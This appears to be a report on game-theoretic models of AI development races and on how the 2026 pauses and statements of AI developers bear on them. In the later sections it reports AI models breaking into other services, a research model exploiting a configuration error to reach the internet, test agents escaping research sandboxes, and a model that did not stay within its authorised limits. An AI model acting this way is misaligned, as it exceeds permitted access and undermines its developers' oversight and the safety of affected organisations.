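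Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that both are known to be rational. The race then has a ceiling at the point where the hazard rate overtakes the rate at which further progress raises a firm's profit. For example, if progress raises profit at a rate of 50% a year, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40% a year, the firms reach the ceiling after 2.3 years, when the hazard rate is 0.5. At that point, a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. Each firm knows this, so it can end the race by stopping first. The argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops knows the rest will see it and follow.

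In this example, the chance that disaster strikes before the firms reach the ceiling is 53% (own arithmetic), so the ceiling doesn't make the race safe. A monopolist with the same profit growth would run the same risk.

Past the ceiling, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. A firm that stops alone gives up its profit growth and leaves the danger in place, so the firms' choices are strategic complements, unlike in chicken.

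News of a rival's stop may also arrive late. With a constant hazard λ, racing forever is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate no higher than

rα/(λ − α + β)

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r is again the discount rate, not resolve. In the paper's main example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1. The formula gives 1/15, so endless racing can sustain itself only if news takes 15 years or more on average. With a hazard of 0.52, the limit falls to about five years. A less dangerous race therefore needs faster news, because racing on costs each firm less.

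If news arrives faster than this, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they may fight a short war of attrition first. When news is fast enough, the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the average time news takes to arrive.

### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then give each firm some chance of being a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. The firms know this chance and everything about each other's payoffs except whether the rival is such a type. Fudenberg and Koh assume the hazard is constant and greater than α, so the race has already passed its ceiling.

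The next table shows what different outcomes are worth to a rational firm in the paper's example, in years of current profit, if news takes two years on average to arrive. I calculated these values from the paper's formulas.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
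| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows.

When the agreed moment comes, a firm might secretly continue until it has confirmation that its rival stopped. If the rival is committed, waiting saves the firm from stopping alone and gains it 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44. If the rival is rational, waiting loses it 10 − 5.45, or 4.55. The agreement therefore holds if the probability that the rival is rational is at least about 9% (odds of 0.44/4.55).

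A firm that stops first, against a rival that would otherwise race on, loses the same 0.44 if the rival is committed. If the rival is rational, it gains 3.24 − 1.18, or 2.07 before rounding. That takes odds of at least 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. These two thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

- **Low trust.** If the chance that a rival is committed is above 91%, no rational firm ever stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster.
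- **Medium trust.** Between 83% and 91%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race forever. Both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect.
- **High trust.** Below 83%, a firm that expects endless racing does better to stop first, so endless racing can't be certain. Stopping at once remains an equilibrium.

In the high-trust zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (b/a)², where a is the odds that a firm is rational and b is those odds at the zone's boundary. If each firm has a 50% chance of being committed, the limit is 0.21², or about 4%. If each has a 20% chance, the limit is 0.3%. But just inside the boundary the limit is close to 100%, so it is only informative when trust is well above the minimum.

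The limit also applies only if both firms are rational. A committed firm never stops, so disaster eventually comes if either firm is committed. If each firm has a 20% chance of being committed, disaster is at least 36% likely.

The thresholds depend heavily on the hazard, so the example in which certain ruin requires a 91% chance of commitment is less reassuring than it sounds. The table varies the hazard and keeps the paper's other values; the arithmetic is my own.

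| Hazard per year | Average time for news | Chance of commitment above which ruin is certain | Chance of commitment below which the high-trust zone begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 91% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 years | 93% | 70% |
| 0.52 | 4 years | 26% | 21% |

At a hazard of 1, racing destroys so much value that a firm will risk stopping even if its rival is probably committed. At 0.52, the hazard is only slightly greater than the growth in profit, so a firm loses little by secretly continuing for a while, and the firms need far more trust. The hazard in the last row is still extreme, with a 41% chance of disaster in a year, but the two percentages depend on how it compares with the other rates. They would be the same if every rate in that row were a tenth as large and news took ten times as long.

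(The paper's example breaks one of its stated conditions, that r should exceed α − β. The values above are finite all the same.)

### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

An agreement to stop together is easier to sustain when firms learn slowly whether their rivals have stopped. A firm that secretly continues must run the risk of disaster until it finds out. Faster news shortens that period, which makes cheating more tempting. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. As news gets faster, it can weaken the agreement before it is fast enough to lead a firm to stop first.

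In the paper's example, suppose a rival has about a 92% chance of being committed. If news takes longer than 2.3 years on average, rational firms can agree to stop at once. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails and no firm is willing to stop first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, a firm gains by stopping first, and early stopping is possible again.

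This reversal occurs only when the chance of commitment is in a narrow range, between about 88% and 93% in the paper's example. With a hazard of 0.52, the range is less than one percentage point wide (own arithmetic). Outside the range, faster news either improves matters or leaves the firms in the same zone. In the paper's example, no speed of news prevents ruin if the chance of commitment is above 95%. The reversal is therefore a weak argument against monitoring in general, but a better one against a small improvement in monitoring when trust is very low and an agreement already exists.

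A different assumption matters more, that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous at the level it has reached. Stopping then spares a firm only the further increase in the hazard, so the race stops when α falls below

(growth of the hazard per year)/(r + hazard)

In the earlier example, the hazard grows at 40% a year and progress raises profit at 50%. The right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, so the race has no ceiling. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would make firms less cautious, because firms that already face a grave danger have less future profit to protect.

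### When firms can slow down and speed up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and the hazard may grow as that gap widens. Each firm sees the other's capability, so the basic model has no private information.

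Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of play, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at the pace of that research. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader advances only as far as its own profit justifies and then pauses.

Starting level with safety research, racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), if the hazard jumps to a constant λ whenever the firms are ahead. Pacing is better for both firms when

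λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If α − β is 0.2 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the dividing line is a hazard of 10% a year. But firms may still race even when they prefer joint pacing to joint racing. The paper considers equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety research. It finds that, of the two patterns, only racing is such an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

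Faster safety research favours pacing, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. Funding safety research may therefore fail to slow a race if each firm still expects the other to go at full speed.

As noted earlier, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. This result assumes that new capability earns no profit and creates no danger until it is deployed. If systems can cause a disaster while still in the laboratory, building a secret lead also endangers the cheater, which might deter cheating. But a secret lead would also expose the rival to a danger it couldn't see.

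Together, these papers suggest that the value of transparency depends on what developers learn. Learning quickly that a rival has broken a pause helps sustain restraint. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped usually helps too, with the narrow exception above. But learning how capable a rival is can make a close race worse if small leads decide the winner. An inspector who confirms whether each developer is keeping to an agreed pace therefore looks more useful than a public ranking of who is ahead.

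### What extra firms do when nothing is hidden

Adding firms can increase the danger even when no firm has private information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, adds market structure to the kind of one-shot race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Its model has no private types, so any effect of splitting the industry among more firms (fragmentation) has to come from competition itself.

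A simple version of the race shows how this can happen, and how it can produce a critical number of firms. (The calculation is this report's own, not the working paper's.) Suppose n firms have the same known capability and all choose safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount δ, it loses δ whenever it wins, which is 1/n of the time. Its chance of winning rises by mδ × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n), and winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it. The loss and the gain are equal when

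s = n/[(n − 1)mη]

When mη is above 1, the firms choose full safety only if there are no more than mη/(mη − 1) of them. At mη = 1.25, that limit is five firms, and groups up to that size run no risk. The chance of disaster is 4% with six firms and 11% with ten, and it approaches 20% as the number of firms grows. The limit falls as the race becomes more decisive or the firms more hostile, and at mη = 2 it is two firms. When mη is below 1, the firms choose full safety however many there are.

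The effect depends on the factor 1 − 1/n, the share of the contest that a firm could win from others. This factor is 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten, so most of the damage comes from the first few entrants. Extending an example from *Racing to Ruin* in which firms compete for shares of a growing market gives the same factor. The ceiling comes after 3.5 years with two firms, 4.3 with five and 4.5 with ten (own arithmetic).

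Hidden types make group size matter in a different way, because each newcomer might be unusually reckless or unusually willing to yield. A regulator who used a group-size result to block or encourage a merger would need to know which mechanism produced it. If the danger comes from competition for shares, evidence about the firms' private attitudes is irrelevant.

### The combination that is missing

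The table compares the models and includes Kambe's war of attrition, which is not about AI but has many players who may be unable to yield.

| Model | Players | What brings catastrophe | What is hidden | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | any number | the winner's lack of safety | capability, in some versions | the best performer always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 2 | the winner's lack of safety, or both sides' | capability, in some versions | how much a small lead counts |
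| *Racing to Ruin* | 2 with never-stopping types | any firm still advancing | whether a rival has stopped or ever will | stopping alone doesn't end the danger |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | 2 | the leader getting ahead of safety research | recent progress, in one version | firms can see and answer each other's moves |
| Kambe | any number | none, only delay | whether a player can yield | one yielder is enough |

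None of these models combines many players, private resolve and players who are committed to never yielding. The models that vary the number of players either include no committed players or assume that everyone's cost of yielding is known. Any model in which a developer may never stop has only two developers, and gives all rational developers the same payoffs.

The two-firm condition for stopping together in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if only the most advanced rival affects a firm's profit and news arrives only when all rivals have stopped. The condition then applies to the chance that every rival is rational. With a hazard of 0.52 and news that takes four years, that chance must be at least 74%. An agreement with one rival can therefore hold if the chance that the rival is committed is at most 26%. The limit falls to 7% for each of four rivals and 3% for each of nine (own arithmetic).

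Private resolve would tighten these limits further. A firm that isn't committed to racing but gains enough from it to break any agreement is as bad for its rivals as one that can't stop. Firms nearly as keen to race would then have more reason to race, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races.

Fear of a committed rival makes firms abandon restraint in this extension of *Racing to Ruin*, but it makes them race less in the earlier one-shot chicken game, which does contain all three ingredients. The results differ because the two models use different catastrophe rules, so a larger model wouldn't show how developers respond to a committed rival unless we also knew which rule applies.

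## Putting in numbers for AI developers in 2026

To apply the one-shot chicken game to AI developers, a modeller needs the number of players, the highest resolve that any of them might have, the chance z that a given developer is committed to racing, and whether one cause would commit several of them together. The evidence is thin, so it is safer to try low and high values than to pick a single value for each. The calculations also assume that a catastrophe takes at least two racers, but with AI one might be enough.

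### How many developers to count

A developer far behind the leaders can't be the second racer, so the count depends on how far behind a developer can be and still be in the race. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the same six-to-twelve-month range is a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag.

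| Longest lag that still counts | Developers included | Count |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| About 6 months | also Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the strongest Chinese developer | 6 |
| About 12 months | all of these and the rest of a Chinese group made up of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi | 12 |

Which row each company belongs in is a judgement, and Meta or SpaceXAI might belong in the first. Amodei's figures are hard to check, and he has an interest in the subject because he heads one of the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. A lag in months can also mislead, because if AI is advancing faster than it was a year ago, a six-month lag is now a wider gap in capability than it was then.

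The right cut-off depends on how long the leaders would have to hold back. A developer six months behind can't catch up during a six-week delay. But if the three leaders stopped for a year, every developer in the last row could reach the leaders' level, so all twelve would have to pause.

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but few could afford to train a stronger one. They count as players if the danger comes from misuse, and twelve players is then far too few, but they can be left out if the danger comes from training the most advanced systems.

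### When restraint is evidence

Restraint is evidence of a developer's type only if a reckless developer would be less likely to show it. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being committed. If committed and strategic developers are equally likely to call for a slowdown, that chance is still 20% after the developer calls for one.

A delay can be more informative. Even a committed developer, which will never give up the race, may stop to repair something, so suppose it would delay a model 30% of the time and a strategic developer would do so 60% of the time. Seeing a delay then lowers the chance that the developer is committed from 20% to 11%. If a committed developer would delay only 5% of the time, that chance falls to 2%. So for each pause or promise, we should ask how much a committed developer would have lost by doing the same, and whether an incident would have forced even that developer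 to act.

### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also got into four other services. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said at a briefing that the standards were not simply a reaction to the break-in. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance".

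In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed with internet access barred.

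A reckless developer would probably have paused as well. Models that break into other companies' systems bring lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, and 11 days is only about an eighth of a three-month lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Like the first pause, this one is weak evidence that OpenAI would yield to a racing rival.

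The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished product probably costs more than a short pause, since customers may go elsewhere. OpenAI also acted on a test result before the public had the model, which counts slightly in its favour. But even a reckless company has reason not to sell a model that exceeds its instructions, and a developer can shelve a release and still use the model in its own research.

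Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. These steps also followed incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though the incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. The pause covered only part of its training, so it would have been easier to imitate than a pause in all training.

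### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is better evidence. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Google, at least, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

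The delay cost Anthropic less than a complete stop would have. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the announcement, so the news could no longer deter those buyers. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amodei's main aims were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for this work, since even a reckless developer would want to protect its weights.

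Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so the company has adopted less than a quarter of the wait he proposes. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

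Anthropic's record suggests that this distinction matters. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead. A cautious developer might drop the pledge because stopping alone wouldn't end the danger, and a reckless one might drop it because it had become inconvenient. The change is therefore weak evidence of which type Anthropic is, but it shows that a developer can easily withdraw a promise. In November, Anthropic held back without an obvious lead, which is more than its revised policy seems to require.

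### What the leaders said

If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in January about pausing if everyone else did, their resolve is zero or less, because they would see no gain in racing alone. But they gave up nothing by saying so, since they would have to pause only if every competitor stopped.

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, which was a rival's accident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, whatever others did. Limits on the speed of progress would need other companies and governments to take part.

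Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Fudenberg and Koh name Altman, Hassabis and Musk among the supporters. A reckless developer could have joined them without sacrificing anything, since a general slowdown would hold back its rivals too. Agreeing to admit evaluators is a greater sacrifice, and OpenAI promised to do that as well.

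In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. That fits his January remark only if in January he was imagining a pause that included those states, or a slowdown short of a pause. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered everyone. His answer would help to place him in the model, because a developer who fears only that China will build AI first has no reason to race if China has stopped, whereas one who wants the benefits of AI soon might race anyway.

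Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. A committed racer might say this to make rivals back down, but someone who thinks each company can manage its own risks might say it too. The delay is weak evidence against Meta being committed to racing, because a company can blame safety when a product is late for other reasons.

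Zuckerberg also didn't sign a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Not signing is weak evidence of resolve, because Musk didn't sign either, and he puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### A range for resolve

None of this gives a figure for resolve, but the leaders' estimates of the danger help to set a range. So far, a second racer has made catastrophe certain. Suppose instead that it brings catastrophe with probability p, and that if disaster doesn't happen, competition leaves the racers with no prize. A player then weighs its gain from racing alone, w, against an expected loss of pL, and its resolve becomes

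w/(pL)

If catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning alone is good, a developer that puts p at 50% has a resolve of 0.2. Its resolve would be 1 at 10% and 2 at 5%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites risk estimates of 10% or more from Musk and Amodei, and quotes Altman as calling the risk "not zero" and Hassabis as calling it "probably non-negligible". Altman's and Hassabis's remarks don't rule out a risk of 5% or less. They also describe the overall danger from AI, not how much a second racer adds to it.

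The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the prize might be worth more. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman has told employees about a possible endgame in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A developer who expected to be that firm, or feared being one of the others, could have very high resolve.

The calculations below use upper bounds of 0.2 and 2. The bound of 0.2 is probably too optimistic because, if the ten-to-one ratio is right, it requires even the least worried developer to put p at 50%.

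### Who might never yield

Investors could commit a company to racing by replacing any manager who slowed down. They don't seem to have done so yet at the two companies that have paused the most. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would hold off going public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic delayed its model soon after its listing. Some investors back several developers (Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic), so pressure from them would be partly shared across developers.

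Governments are the most likely shared cause. Huamani and Chan list President Trump's pushback among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive. His opposition affects every American developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back after he voiced it, so it has not committed them to racing. Its main effect has been to make a law binding their rivals less likely. Officials would commit companies to racing if they punished them for slowing down, for example by cancelling contracts. The Chinese government could do the same to its own developers.

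The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, describes a milder shared cause, the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. This pressure raises the cost of yielding but doesn't make yielding impossible, so it should be included in resolve rather than in z.

A developer might also race because its founder thinks the danger is imaginary. This cause is closer to independent, since it depends on one person's beliefs. With the ten-to-one ratio, a founder who puts p at 1% has a resolve of 10. In a group of twelve, that founder would race unless each rival had at least a 48% chance of racing, so the founder is close to committed. Opposing regulation doesn't imply thinking the danger is imaginary. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", but his complaint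 was that nobody would watch the regulators and that the rules would protect the biggest companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each held something back this year. Suppose we accept this as proof that none of the three is committed. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary committed developer and one imaginary uncommitted developer to those observed, which would put z, the probability that the next developer is committed, at one in five. Lowering that estimate to 5% would require observing 18 developers, all uncommitted, and there aren't that many. If a single cause explains how all American developers behave, the three count as one observation, and the estimate rises to one in three.

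The calculations use 5% and 20%. The 5% figure has to rest on a judgement about these companies, because there are too few of them to establish it.

### What the model gives

The table shows the chance that two or more developers race, if resolve is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to its upper bound (own arithmetic). "Shared" means one cause commits either all the developers or none.

| Highest resolve | z | Commitment | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
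|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | independent | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 5% | shared | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | independent | 10% | 34% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 20% | shared | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | independent | 34% | 45% | 52% |
| 2 | 5% | shared | 36% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 20% | independent | 38% | 51% | 73% |
| 2 | 20% | shared | 46% | 54% | 60% |

The results range too widely, from 2% to 73%, to be useful as a forecast, but they show which inputs matter. Raising the highest resolve from 0.2 to 2 adds 31 percentage points on average. Going from three developers to twelve adds 19, and raising z from 5% to 20% adds 17. Switching between independent and shared commitment changes the result by 10 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down.

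Resolve still ranks first, at 27 points, if its lower bound is raised to 0.5 so that it varies fourfold, like the number of developers and z. In the ranking above it varies tenfold, and that wider range alone could have put it first.

Resolve makes no difference when there are twelve developers and each has an independent chance z of 20% of being committed. All strategic developers then yield at either bound, so the whole 73% comes from committed ones. More generally, z matters most when strategic developers are cautious. With twelve developers, independent commitment and a highest resolve of 0.2, raising z from 5% to 20% adds 61 percentage points.

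The number of developers makes almost no difference when resolve is low and commitment is shared, so a modeller who took the low bound and attributed all commitment to a single government would conclude that new entrants are harmless. The same modeller would conclude that they are very dangerous after assuming independent commitment and a z of 20%.

Commitment could also be partly shared. Suppose the US and Chinese governments each have a 20% chance, independently, of committing all their own developers. If either government's developers would be enough racers, the chance of having enough among the twelve developers is 36%. It would be 20% if a single shared cause committed all twelve, and 73% if each developer committed independently.

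The table shows only how often two or more developers race. If that brings disaster with probability p, the chance of disaster is the figure in the table multiplied by p. Among six developers with a highest resolve of 2 and an independent 5% chance of commitment, two or more race 45% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 2% if p is 5%, as the least worried developers believe, but about 22% if p is 50%. High resolve is therefore much more dangerous when it comes from underestimating the danger than when the danger really is small.

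### What would narrow the range

Resolve depends on what a developer's leaders believe and want, and outsiders mostly see press statements. Evaluators inside the companies could see more. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The evaluators may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all of its safety information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could be misused.

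Such evaluators can most easily check conduct, such as whether a paused training run really stopped. To learn about resolve, they would need to study decisions in which caution meant giving something up. They could record every case in which safety staff asked for a delay, along with its length, the expected loss of revenue, the risk the staff reported and the managers' decision. With enough cases, they could see how much risk a company accepts for a given gain, much as experimenters find the point at which a subject stops giving up a token. Evaluators could also look for commitment in loan terms, investor agreements and government contracts that penalise delay.

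Better measurement of resolve could change the result considerably. With six developers, each with an independent 5% chance of commitment, the model gives 45% when the highest resolve is 2. If evaluators could establish that no developer's resolve was above 1, and they all knew this, the figure would fall to 23% (own arithmetic).

OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is an example of the private-information problem. As a step towards shared standards, it published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reveals a developer's capability but not its resolve, and in a close race, knowing a rival's capability can make developers less careful.

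Inside access has weaknesses too. thezvi argues that companies don't show evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property, and that a company could game its risk reports. Managers may also act more cautiously when they know someone is recording their decisions. Evaluators can study only the companies that let them in, but the result depends most on the developer with the highest resolve, and that developer may well keep them out.
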